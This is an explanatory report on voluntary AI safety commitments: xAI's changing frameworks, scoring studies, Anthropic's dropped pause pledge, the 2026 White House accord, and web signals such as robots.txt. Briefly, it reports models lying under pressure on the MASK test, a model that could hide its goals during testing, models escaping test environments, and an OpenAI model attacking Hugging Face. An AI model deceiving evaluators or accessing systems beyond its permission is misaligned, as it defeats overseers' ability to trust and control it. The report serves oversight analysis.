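| August 2025 | Current models | Two | None |
| December 2025 | Current models | The same two | California's SB 53 |
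| June 2026 | Frontier models | None | EU AI Act, through its code |

The August version, xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), was an improvement in some respects. It applied to models that people were using. It listed the steps in making a biological or chemical weapon at which xAI's filters should block help, such as getting around controls on supplies. It also required that a model answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry.

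The other limit was a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on a test called MASK. The test compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie. In one example, a model plays a marketing assistant at a zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. If the model says yes in that role but no when asked neutrally, it has lied.

AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* makes two convincing objections to using this test as a safeguard against losing control of a model. The test's limit of one lie in two is very lenient. More importantly, a model hiding its own goals could behave honestly during the test and still be dangerous afterwards, so even a much stricter limit would not reveal it.

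xAI also weakened its plan for emergencies. In the draft, it wrote that on learning of an imminent catastrophe it "would immediately notify" the police and other agencies. In August this became something it "may" do if it decides that notification is warranted.

A week after publishing the August version, xAI released a programming model, Grok Code Fast 1, that scored 71.9% for dishonesty on MASK. According to Gallagher's article for the Midas Project, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, xAI said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. The framework contained no such exception. It did allow xAI to release a model when the expected benefits outweighed the risk on a particular benchmark, but that is different from the explanation xAI gave. Gallagher adds that loss of control is arguably a greater risk with models that write and run code. xAI's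 later Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49%, just under the limit.

### SB 53, the EU code or Seoul?

By the time of the third version, xAI had a legal reason to publish a framework. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also report serious incidents, within 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation.

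SB 53 therefore gives legal backing to a document that each company writes itself. This is a clever way to regulate a fast-changing field, since legislators don't have to choose the tests. But a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less.

xAI dated its third version, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), 30 December 2025, two days before the law took effect. It stated that the document complied with the California law and adopted the law's definition of catastrophic risk, which starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The August version had focused on events with more than 100 deaths or the same amount of damage. xAI also added a sentence about reviewing catastrophic risks before using a model widely inside the company, a subject the law covers too.

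Most of the rest came from the August text. A footnote and page number from that version appear in the middle of a bullet point, so xAI probably adapted the document in a hurry.

The June 2026 version, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), is quite different. It takes its terms and much of its procedure from the safety chapter of the EU code, which xAI had signed. It adopts the code's four main risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. xAI promised a full risk assessment at least once a year, with smaller evaluations after events such as a serious incident. The document took effect about a month before the Commission gained the power to fine model developers.

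xAI now also promised to go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if it judged the risks acceptable. This is the closest any of the four versions comes to the Seoul promise not to develop a model that is too dangerous. METR had found no condition for halting development in xAI's earlier framework.

However, xAI's new document omits the two numerical limits. It refers to "risk tiers" without describing them, so an outsider can't tell whether a model has crossed one. Under the Seoul commitments, outsiders should be able to tell, and a company that changes its approach should explain why. xAI doesn't explain in the document why the limits are gone. It may have given the Commission more detail in private. It may also have dropped the limits because a published number is easy to break and, since January, breaking one could lead to a fine.

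None of the four versions mentions Seoul, though this alone doesn't prove much. The best evidence that the Seoul commitments affected xAI is the draft's timing. xAI published it full of blanks on the day the summit opened, which a company with no deadline would have had little reason to do. The reason for the August version is less clear, because it followed months of public criticism but also came less than three weeks after the EU's duties for general-purpose models began. The last two versions were clearly written to meet California and EU requirements.

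The Seoul commitments seem to have led xAI to publish something, while legislation probably accounts for most of what came later. But Zhang and colleagues write that companies' voluntary frameworks informed the rules in the EU and California, as well as a similar New York law that takes effect in January 2027. The commitments may therefore have influenced companies more through legislators than directly.

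### How much the frameworks commit companies to

The most detailed comparison comes from the research group SaferAI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, adapted mainly from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance (who makes decisions and who checks them).

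One or two researchers initially scored each framework from 0% to 100% on each criterion, and two others checked the scores for consistency. Firm promises such as "we will" scored higher than vague ones such as "we may consider". The group published its reasoning for every score, so a company that disagrees can see which passage led to the result.

The scores were low:

| Company | Overall score |
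|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% |
| OpenAI | 33% |
| G42 | 24% |
| Meta | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% |
| Microsoft | 18% |
| Amazon | 18% |
| xAI | 16% |
| Nvidia | 16% |
| Magic | 11% |
| Naver | 10% |
| Cohere | 8% |

The median score was 18%. Almost no company described a process for discovering kinds of risk it had not already considered. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it relied on words like "severe" without saying how to measure them. Plans for preventing loss of control mostly described future research. Few companies had an independent check on management, and seven of the twelve scored zero for internal auditing. xAI scored 5% on reducing risks, the lowest of any company.

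Stelling and colleagues describe their standard as aspirational and acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field, because older industries have had decades to develop their practices. Those are good reasons not to treat 34% as a failing grade. But inexperience can't fully explain the median score, because a company would score 54% if it copied the best practice that other frontier developers had already written down for each criterion.

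The study scores what companies wrote and doesn't test whether the promised processes are any good, so a careful company with a brief framework could rank below a careless one with a detailed framework. The focus on published text is still reasonable for checking the Seoul commitments, because the companies had promised to publish their frameworks. Another limitation is that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which came third, though the researchers disclosed this.

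### The governments' missing thresholds

Governments had promised to do part of this work themselves. On 22 May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union issued a statement (Australian Government, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). They planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe without safeguards. They also planned to define the capabilities that could create those risks, such as helping someone acquire a biological weapon or evading human oversight. They aimed to have proposals ready before the Paris summit.

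The host government described this more confidently. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, countries had agreed "for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, said that companies would set the thresholds beyond which they would not release a model, while countries would "collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe".

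The countries do not appear to have published any shared thresholds, in Paris or since. The first full *International AI Safety Report*, which they had also wanted before the summit, came out in January 2025. The report was easier to produce because independent experts wrote it as a review of the science and did not have to decide how much risk was acceptable. To set shared thresholds, governments would have had to agree on how much risk to accept, and possibly to act when one of their own companies crossed a limit.

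Progress since then has been modest. In the second edition of the report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found that most risk management was still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions were starting to require some practices by law. In a foreword, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw described global risk management frameworks as "still immature, with limited quantitative benchmarks". Britain, which co-hosted the Seoul summit, still has no agreed definition of an acceptable risk.

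SB 53 comes closer than most rules to a common threshold, since it defines a catastrophe by deaths and dollar damage. But it leaves developers to decide which abilities make a model too dangerous to release, and the EU code similarly asks them to define their own risk tiers.

Companies may have scored so badly on defining acceptable risk partly because they had no shared thresholds. A developer that alone sets a strict limit could lose business to a competitor with a looser one. This doesn't fully excuse the companies, because they had promised to set thresholds whether or not governments agreed on any.

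### Disputes over finished frameworks

A published framework can still be open to interpretation. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first model it had placed in its "High" category for cybersecurity. According to Gallagher, this classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions.

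OpenAI replied that its framework was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. OpenAI had no robust way to measure that ability. Outside critics Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler concluded that the wording was clear.

Google had a similar dispute that month. It had promised new evaluations whenever an update materially increased performance. An updated version of its Deep Think mode then scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about evaluations, Google first said that the older model's evaluations still applied. It later added that it had run further tests showing the update was safe to launch.

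Both companies may have had good technical reasons for their decisions, but they were interpreting rules they had written themselves. Before release, no independent body could decide what the rules required, so users had the new models while outsiders were still arguing about it.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

A company can also change a clear framework. Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, before the Seoul summit. It committed to pause development if its safety measures were not good enough for a model's abilities. Anthropic removed that commitment in version 3.0 of the policy, in February 2026.

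Anthropic's main reason was competition. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that it could not make unilateral commitments while its competitors were "blazing ahead". If one company pauses and the others continue, the dangerous model may be built almost as soon, possibly by a less careful developer.

Karnofsky gave another reason, which Gallagher also reports. Under the old policy, finding that a model had crossed a threshold could force a slowdown that would badly hurt the business, which created "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. But this is a weakness of if-then commitments, because the people who run the tests work for the company that would have to stop.

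Critics respond that a promise to pause is useful only if it holds when pausing is expensive. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors would not accept the cost. METR's policy director, whose organization had helped Anthropic develop the original policy, called the change "more evidence that society is not prepared" for catastrophic risks from AI. The director also worried that without clear thresholds, risk could rise so gradually that no single step would cause alarm.

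Anthropic's argument is a reasonable case against relying on unilateral promises, but it doesn't show that a company should drop the promise altogether. Anthropic could, for example, have promised to pause if its main competitors did the same. Pressure on the people who run the tests is also a reason to have outsiders run them.

It is unclear whether Anthropic broke the Seoul commitments. One of the eight numbered commitments is not to develop a model whose risks are too high. Dropping the pause contradicts this promise, the clearest in the text, if the commitments are read strictly. But the AGORA copy also contains a sentence allowing the approaches set out in all eight to evolve if companies explain why, which Anthropic did. On a lenient reading, a signatory can drop almost anything as long as it publishes its reasons.

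SB 53 did not prevent the change either. Just before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate document to satisfy it, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Gallagher describes as much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. The more detailed policy stayed voluntary, so Anthropic could remove the pause from it without changing the compliance framework. Anthropic has kept revising the voluntary policy, which had reached version 3.4 by the time of METR's *Published company policies*.

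Dean Ball, a policy analyst whom Gallagher quotes, sees this flexibility as an advantage. He argues that the technology is changing too quickly for legislators to define the best standards and that technologists should take the lead. Gallagher agrees that politicians shouldn't write the technical rules, but would give the job to an independent expert body under government supervision, as the United States does with accounting standards. Such a body could still update the rules as models improve, but a developer could no longer remove a requirement just because it had become expensive.

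## The White House pledges of 2023 and the accord of 2026

In July 2023, almost a year before the Seoul summit, seven American developers signed eight voluntary safety commitments at the request of the Biden White House. Nine more companies joined later. The text was complete when they signed it, so it is a useful benchmark for the unfinished codes. But when researchers later looked for public evidence that the companies had kept their commitments, they found it for only about half of what they checked.

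In September 2026 six companies signed a shorter accord with President Trump. They agreed to adopt safety controls and have outsiders audit them, but in early December they were still working on the minimum standards for those controls. Trump had also ordered a voluntary system for examining new models before release, and his administration has kept the system's terms secret.

### Pledges meant to last until regulation

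Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed first. Eight more companies signed that September, including Nvidia, IBM and Cohere. Apple joined in July 2024, on the day NIST released the first draft of its misuse guidelines, which remain unfinished. The White House (2024) called the pledges "cornerstones of responsible AI innovation".

The July 2023 version applied only to models more powerful than any available at the time, including GPT-4. For the companies that signed in September, the White House changed this to models more powerful than the company's own best one. Otherwise, smaller developers could have signed without taking on any obligations until they built a model more powerful than GPT-4.

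The companies said they intended to follow the pledges until regulations on the same issues came into force. It is unclear whose regulations would count. The EU and California now regulate some of these issues, but Congress does not appear to have passed a general law on frontier AI. A company could argue that some of its pledges have expired, though a critic could disagree.

Nobody seems to have formally withdrawn the pledges. In January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which was supposed to build on them, but he left the pledges in place. They have lasted without any effort because the companies never had to renew them or report on them as a whole.

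### Sixteen companies and thirty indicators

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) was the first comprehensive check of whether the signatories kept their pledges. The researchers divided the eight pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a passage from the text, and scored all 16 signatories. A company got a point only if its own published documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. Leaks and news reports did not count, and the researchers stopped collecting evidence on 31 December 2024.

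The wording of the pledges made compliance hard to judge. For example, the companies had promised to "empower" their trust and safety teams, the staff who deal with harmful uses of a product. Wang and colleagues required a company to identify such a team and show that it had adequate resources or the authority to act, which only Google and Inflection did.

Two researchers independently made all 480 decisions and agreed on 76% of them. The whole group then discussed the rest. Disagreement on 24% is fairly high for yes-or-no questions, and the researchers blamed much of it on ambiguous pledges and on how much detail companies published.

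The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%. The averages for the eight pledges varied even more:

| What the companies promised | Average score |
|---|---|
| Make AI-generated audio and images identifiable | 92% |
| Report on models' abilities, limits and safety tests | 64% |
| Research risks to society and protect privacy and children | 55% |
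| Share information about risks with companies and governments | 53% |
| Have employees and outsiders attack models to find weaknesses | 35% |
| Use AI on major social problems and educate the public | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report weaknesses | 34% |
| Protect model weights from theft and leaks | 17% |

Wang and colleagues give two versions of the last figure. In their summary, the average for protecting weights is 17%, with 11 companies at zero, but in their detailed results it is 23%, with ten at zero. The whole difference comes from the data analysis company Palantir, which has no points in the summary and full marks in the detailed results. Protecting weights is the worst-documented pledge in both versions.

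The low score for rewarding outsiders who report flaws is more surprising. A company that pays for such reports normally wants people to know about it, so secrecy does not explain the score well. Some companies ran such programmes without making clear that they covered AI. Salesforce, for example, cited its existing programme as evidence that it had kept the pledge, but Wang and colleagues gave it no point because it had not specified that the programme included its AI systems.

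Sharing information with governments had one of the lowest scores of any indicator. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point, for agreements that gave the U.S. AI Safety Institute access to their models. All 16 companies got a point for joining a forum where they could share information, which is much easier to document than giving a government new information. They qualified because they all belonged to the institute's consortium.

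### Disclosure is not the same as conduct

The scores measure what companies published, but only one of the eight pledges required them to publish anything. A company could have guarded its weights well, said nothing about it, and scored zero. Some secrecy is desirable, since a detailed description of a security system could help a thief. But at least one company had met each of the three indicators on weights, so others could probably have disclosed more without much danger.

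The method also made the scores too generous. Half the companies made no audio or image models, so they automatically got full marks on the pledge to make AI-generated audio and images identifiable. That pledge was worth four of the 30 points, or 13 percentage points of a company's total. The eight companies that did make such models still averaged 84%.

Wang and colleagues also gave a company credit for a helpful step even when something else it did worked against that step. Meta got its point for protecting children because it worked with two child protection organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child sexual exploitation. This is a reasonable way to score such a vague pledge, but it means that a point does not reflect the company's overall conduct.

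Apple's score is a little unfair because it signed only five months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence, while the others had at least 15 months. It got four points for belonging to the consortium, reporting what its models could do, researching AI safety and advancing privacy.

The scores also don't measure whether the pledges changed what companies did. Wang and colleagues did not score the companies' practices before July 2023, or score developers that never signed, such as xAI and Mistral AI. Their automated search covered what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, so it could also turn up practices from the six months before the first pledges. OpenAI's score of 83% therefore means that it had publicly documented most of the listed practices, but it could have adopted many of them without the pledges.

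The pattern of scores gives some reason to suspect that companies mostly did what already suited them. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps advertise them. None had met the indicator on helping citizens understand the technology and its limits, which is harder to turn into sales. But the pattern could partly reflect what companies chose to disclose, since they have more reason to write about things that help them sell.

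The six highest scores belonged to the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced AI. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies. The pledges might have led to the forum, since its four founders set it up in the same month that they promised to "establish or join" a forum on safety. But they may have already planned it when they made the promise. Company size may also explain some of the gap in scores, because the members include most of the largest American developers, which have more staff to run tests and write reports than a company like Stability AI.

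Early signatories also scored better, with the July 2023 group averaging 69% and the September group 45%. Wang and colleagues doubt that the two extra months explain the gap, and suspect that the pledges were a better match for the first group's business. That seems right, since the White House started with companies that build large models and later gave almost the same text to companies that mainly sell software.

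A better test would take fairly little work, because Wang and colleagues published their indicators and the reasons for their scores. Someone could apply the same indicators to developers that did not sign, using documents from before and after the pledges. If xAI and Mistral AI had improved as much as the signatories, it would be hard to credit the pledges with the change.

### Recommendations for the next set of pledges

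Wang and colleagues made three recommendations to governments. The first was to word commitments precisely, stating a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. "Protect children" states neither. It could mean stopping a model from producing abusive images or limiting how young children use a chatbot, and a company that did one could still neglect the other.

They also recommended tailoring commitments to each company's role. A promise to protect model weights means little from a company that mostly builds products on other developers' models. The White House had already tried this in its 2024 commitments on image-based sexual abuse, which gave Meta and Microsoft different duties because they run different platforms.

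The last recommendation was to let the public verify what companies had done. Each company could, for example, publish a report six months after signing that listed its actions on every commitment. Wang and colleagues especially wanted the reports to show whether a company had changed its behaviour because of the commitment. They praised Anthropic for a web page that pairs its promises with its actions, but noted that the page did not prove the company had met their standard or the White House's.

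Self-reporting would not settle the question, because a company can choose what to credit for its changes. But a report written after six months would at least have recorded some dates while employees still remembered why they had made a change. By the time Wang and colleagues scored the pledges, it was too late to recover much of that information.

### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (his administration's term for AI) with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, and with Elon Musk, whose xAI is now part of SpaceX. Musk's company was the only one of the six that had not signed the 2023 pledges. Amazon and Microsoft, which were in the first group to sign the pledges, did not sign the accord.

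Each company agreed to implement "robust internal controls" and bring in an "independent external auditor" to assess whether the controls work, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). A committee of the company's board would evaluate the reports from its internal and external auditors. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* lists four layers, these three and internal monitoring.

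The structure is much like the one large companies use for their accounts, where employees check the books, an outside firm audits them and a board committee reads the results. That model is sensible, but a financial auditor compares the accounts with detailed standards that the company did not write. In the accord, the companies and the White House agreed on who would do the checking before they had agreed on what a control should achieve.

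The accord is better targeted than the 2023 pledges, because it covers six companies that all develop models. An outside audit is also more serious verification than anything in the pledges. But the accord is less precise. The pledges filled three pages and named particular dangers, such as models that copy themselves or help people make biological weapons. The accord is a single page, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described it as "deliberately light-touch". It also does not appear to require anyone to publish an audit, so Wang and colleagues could not score it the way they scored the pledges.

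Many details were undecided when the companies signed. Trump said about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" but had not named them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told reporters that the mechanism for addressing the risks was "still under discussion", and Basu reports that he called the accord only "a start". David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, was more satisfied and said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

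Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally binding. The parties wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. This is weaker than the 2023 clause, in which the companies seemed to expect regulation. On the day he signed, Trump promised that the government would not support calls for "guardrails" or other restrictions, so the threat of a new law was not very convincing.

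The officials who oversee the accord do have other powers. Trump chose the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission to lead the task force responsible for it, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). The commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and a public promise that a company never meant to keep might count as deception. In mid-October the task force told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). It does not seem to have explained what the penalty would be.

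### Deadlines for December and January

The accord had no dates. On 3 December 2026 the task force met the six companies, and the White House then published a timetable, as set out by Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| What each company should do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
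| Hire an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a plan, with dates, for technical controls on its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have independent board members meet to check that it is following the accord | 31 January 2027 |

The dates make the accord more concrete, and outsiders can check some of them. They also clarify the purpose of the controls. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post, companies should monitor their models' alignment "to ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". This aim fits events of the previous summer, such as the OpenAI model's attack on Hugging Face.

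The dates are in an odd order, though, because a company has to hire its auditor by the end of December but can wait until the end of January to adopt the standards the auditor would check. It may have to choose a firm before it knows what expertise the audit will need. The auditor could help write the standards, but it would then be judging its own work. There is also no deadline for finishing the audit, and the board committee's January meeting is only a goal. If the auditors have just started by then, the committee will have little to review.

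Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, called the arrangement a "giant loophole" and asked who would audit the auditors. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI audits, so she has a commercial interest in stricter rules about who may do them. Her question is still fair, because each company chooses and presumably pays its own auditor, and an auditor that is too critical may lose the client. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, raises a problem that even a fully independent auditor would face, which is that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

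### What would count as finishing the accord

The accord is formally finished, since the companies have signed it, but in practice it is closer to an outline. A company could meet all three December deadlines by naming a team, signing a contract and announcing a plan, without making its models any safer.

The minimum standards are missing from the text. A requirement to "monitor agents appropriately" would give an auditor almost nothing to check. A company could instead promise to record every connection a model makes from a test machine to the internet, have a person review unexpected ones within a day, and stop the test if nobody can explain them. An auditor could then check a given week's records to see whether employees had followed the rule.

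A reasonable test of whether the accord is finished would therefore have three parts:

- Each company has published standards that are specific enough for it to fail.
- An auditor without other business ties to the company has completed at least one review against them.
- The public can find out the auditor's conclusion, even if the company removes details that would help an attacker.

The timetable doesn't guarantee any of these. The standards are "internal", so the companies may not publish them, and each of the six may write a different set. That would make the standards hard to compare, but they would still be better than none.

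The accord's effects will also be hard to identify. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of the steps in some form or had promised to. The 2023 pledges, for example, included testing by independent experts. A company that hires its existing outside testers as its auditor by 31 December will meet the deadline without doing much new. The board committees may be a better sign of change if they ask for things that the company's managers had not planned.

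Opinions of the accord mostly follow views of self-regulation. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought it balanced regulation with the freedom to innovate, including on safety. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, was sceptical of relying so heavily on companies to police themselves, citing the recent hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. The accord does little about that race, because a company that spends months on an audit has no assurance that its competitors will do the same.

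### Early access for the government

The accord was Trump's second voluntary arrangement for frontier AI in 2026. On 2 June he had signed an executive order on AI innovation and security, with no public ceremony, according to PPC Land. The order provides for a voluntary framework for the government to examine "covered frontier models" before release. National security agencies would get up to 30 days to examine the models that are best at hacking. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) points out that the order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch.

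This partly restored the reporting duties in Biden's order, which Trump had revoked on his first day back in office. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, welcomed the new order but complained that the administration had to "redo something it hastily dismantled" (O'Brien, 2026).

Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls, which are binding rules on the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) treats the result as a licensing system in practice, although the order itself disclaims any licensing requirement.

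The terms of the framework are still secret. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about it. Outsiders therefore can't find out which models it covers, what the agencies test, or what happens if they find something alarming.

### Is the access voluntary?

Signing is legally voluntary, because a developer breaks no rule by refusing. It is harder to say whether a large American developer could refuse without expecting to suffer for it.

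Other developers saw the government take Anthropic's best products off the market for 19 days. They are likely to remember this when an official asks for early access, whether or not the official mentions it. The action does not prove that the government punishes refusals. The framework was only ten days old and can hardly have been operating, and the Commerce Department may have acted because of what the models could do.

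The interruption of British testing in September suggests that developers take White House requests seriously. They also have ordinary reasons to cooperate, such as free expert testing and a chance to win government contracts, so they are probably not responding to pressure alone.

The arrangement therefore looks voluntary in law but much less so in practice, at least for the few companies that build the most capable models. That is not necessarily bad for safety, since a request backed by a credible threat may get the government access that a purely voluntary code would not. But because the framework is unpublished, outsiders cannot judge how well it works, and officials can treat two similar models differently without explaining why. Under a published licensing law, a developer would know what it had to show and how long the government could take, and could go to court if officials ignored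 the rules.

Some secrecy is justified, because developers could train models to pass the agencies' hacking tests if they were published, and criminals might learn from them. But the government could safely publish the definition of a covered model, the length of the review and the procedure after a bad result. Unless it does, other governments cannot copy the framework's clauses, buyers cannot put them in contracts, and courts cannot use them as evidence of reasonable care. NIST's unfinished guidelines are more useful in that respect, since anyone can still read them.

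### The Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, an international text from 9 November 2026, has similar gaps. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026), the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. A company can therefore decide that outside testing isn't appropriate for a model and still claim to have kept its promise. The alerts could be more valuable, because a developer that learns how a competitor's model escaped its test environment can check its own for the same weakness. They will be less useful without Google and Meta, whose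 models also broke into other companies' systems during tests in 2026.

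## Robots.txt, Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control

The White House accord and the Paris Call are too recent for anyone to know what they will change. Some web signals have much longer records. Website owners use robots.txt to ask automated programs to stay away from some pages. A person uses Do Not Track or Global Privacy Control, both sent by the browser, to ask websites to limit what they do with that person's data.

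Companies could honour or ignore each signal while its specification was unfinished, and outsiders can often see which they did. Search engines followed robots.txt for decades before it became a standard. Most of the advertising industry ignored Do Not Track, and the group writing its specification closed without producing a standard. Global Privacy Control is still a draft, but California has penalized companies for ignoring it.

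### Robots.txt as an informal proposal

The software engineer Martijn Koster proposed robots.txt in 1994, when badly written crawlers were overloading web servers. A site publishes a text file at a fixed address, naming crawlers and listing the paths they should not fetch. The file doesn't block anything, so it works only if crawlers read it and choose to comply. Koster wrote in the proposal that it was not an official standard and that nobody enforced it.

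Robots.txt remained an informal standard for 28 years, until the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, published it as RFC 9309 in September 2022. The major search engines had been following it long before then.

Search engines lost little by complying with robots.txt. Most sites wanted people to find them, so they usually excluded only pages that nobody would search for, such as shopping baskets and duplicate copies. Skipping those pages also saved the search engine work. If a crawler ignored the file, site owners could block it, and the search engine would then lose the site's useful pages as well.

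AI companies have less reason to comply, because the pages that sites now want to protect are often the ones valuable to those companies. Sites also get fewer visitors in return. Google sends an average of 678 human visitors to a site for every one from an AI application, according to the bot-monitoring company TollBit in Digiday's *In Graphic Detail*. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that 10.6% of the top million websites fully blocked GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, in August and September 2025. Among the thousand most visited sites, the figure was 25.2%.

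### How far AI crawlers comply

TollBit has published the most widely quoted measurements. It checks requests from the AI bots it can identify against the robots.txt files of the sites they visit:

| Period | What TollBit measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | AI bot requests that bypassed robots.txt | 13% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | AI bot requests that bypassed robots.txt | 30% |
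| First half of 2026, Europe | AI page fetchers that reached disallowed pages | About 15% |

The 2025 figures suggest that compliance was worsening quickly, especially since TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) put an earlier share at only about 3.3%. The 2026 figure is lower, but it covers only one region and one kind of bot, so it does not show a recovery.

Page fetchers are bots that load a page when someone asks a chatbot a question. TollBit counts any request to a disallowed page as a bypass, even if the bot's operator never promised to follow robots.txt for that kind of request. According to PPC Land (2026), OpenAI says in its documentation that the rules may not apply to its fetcher, ChatGPT-User, because a person started the request. In December 2025, OpenAI removed a promise that this bot would comply. Perplexity takes a similar position, as does Google for its own fetchers, while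 Anthropic says all three of its bots follow robots.txt.

Part of the measured decline in compliance reflects a dispute about what robots.txt covers. In the last quarter of 2025, 42% of ChatGPT-User's requests reached content on sites that had explicitly blocked it. Digiday reports that over the second half of that year, crawling for training fell by around 15% and fetching for chatbot answers rose by about a third. The overall bypass rate could have risen simply because more of the traffic came from bots whose operators consider them exempt.

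TollBit also sells publishers a way to charge bots for access, so it benefits when publishers worry about scraping, and its customers may not be typical of the web. But its count leaves out any crawler that successfully disguises itself as a human reader. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) describes a controlled experiment that avoids some of these problems. Researchers put test robots.txt files on their own servers and watched which self-declared bots obeyed. They too found that compliance varied by category of bot.

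The publication of RFC 9309 seems to have mattered little. Compliance was good when robots.txt was an informal proposal, and the problems came after it was a finished standard, when the pages had become more valuable to the companies collecting them.

Many sites no longer rely on robots.txt alone. Since 15 September 2026, Cloudflare has by default blocked training crawlers and page fetchers on pages with advertisements, for domains new to its network. A block is harder to ignore than a text file, but excluding crawlers can reduce a site's traffic. Researchers at Rutgers and Wharton found that news publishers that disallowed AI crawlers in robots.txt lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks.

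### Do Not Track

Do Not Track was a short line that a browser added to its requests for web pages to show that the user did not want to be tracked. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) endorsed the idea in December 2010, and by April 2011 Firefox, Internet Explorer and Safari could all send the signal. That September, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the main standards body for the web, set up a working group to define the signal.

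The group split its work between two documents. One described how a browser sends the signal and how a website replies. The other, *Tracking Compliance and Scope* (Doty, West and colleagues, 2019), set out what a company has to do after receiving the signal. The technical format was comparatively easy to settle, and most of the conflict was over what the signal meant.

Privacy advocates wanted Do Not Track to stop advertising companies from collecting data about a user's visits to different sites. Many advertisers were willing to stop showing advertisements based on those visits, but wanted to keep collecting data for purposes such as measurement and fraud prevention. A compromise would have had to specify which purposes were allowed and how long companies could keep the data.

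Microsoft made the dispute worse in 2012 by announcing that its next browser would send the Do Not Track signal by default. Advertisers replied that a default was not a user's choice and that they would not honour it. This argument suited them, but it had some merit, since the signal was supposed to express a preference. Honouring requests from everyone who used a popular browser would also cost advertisers much more than honouring requests from the few people who changed a setting.

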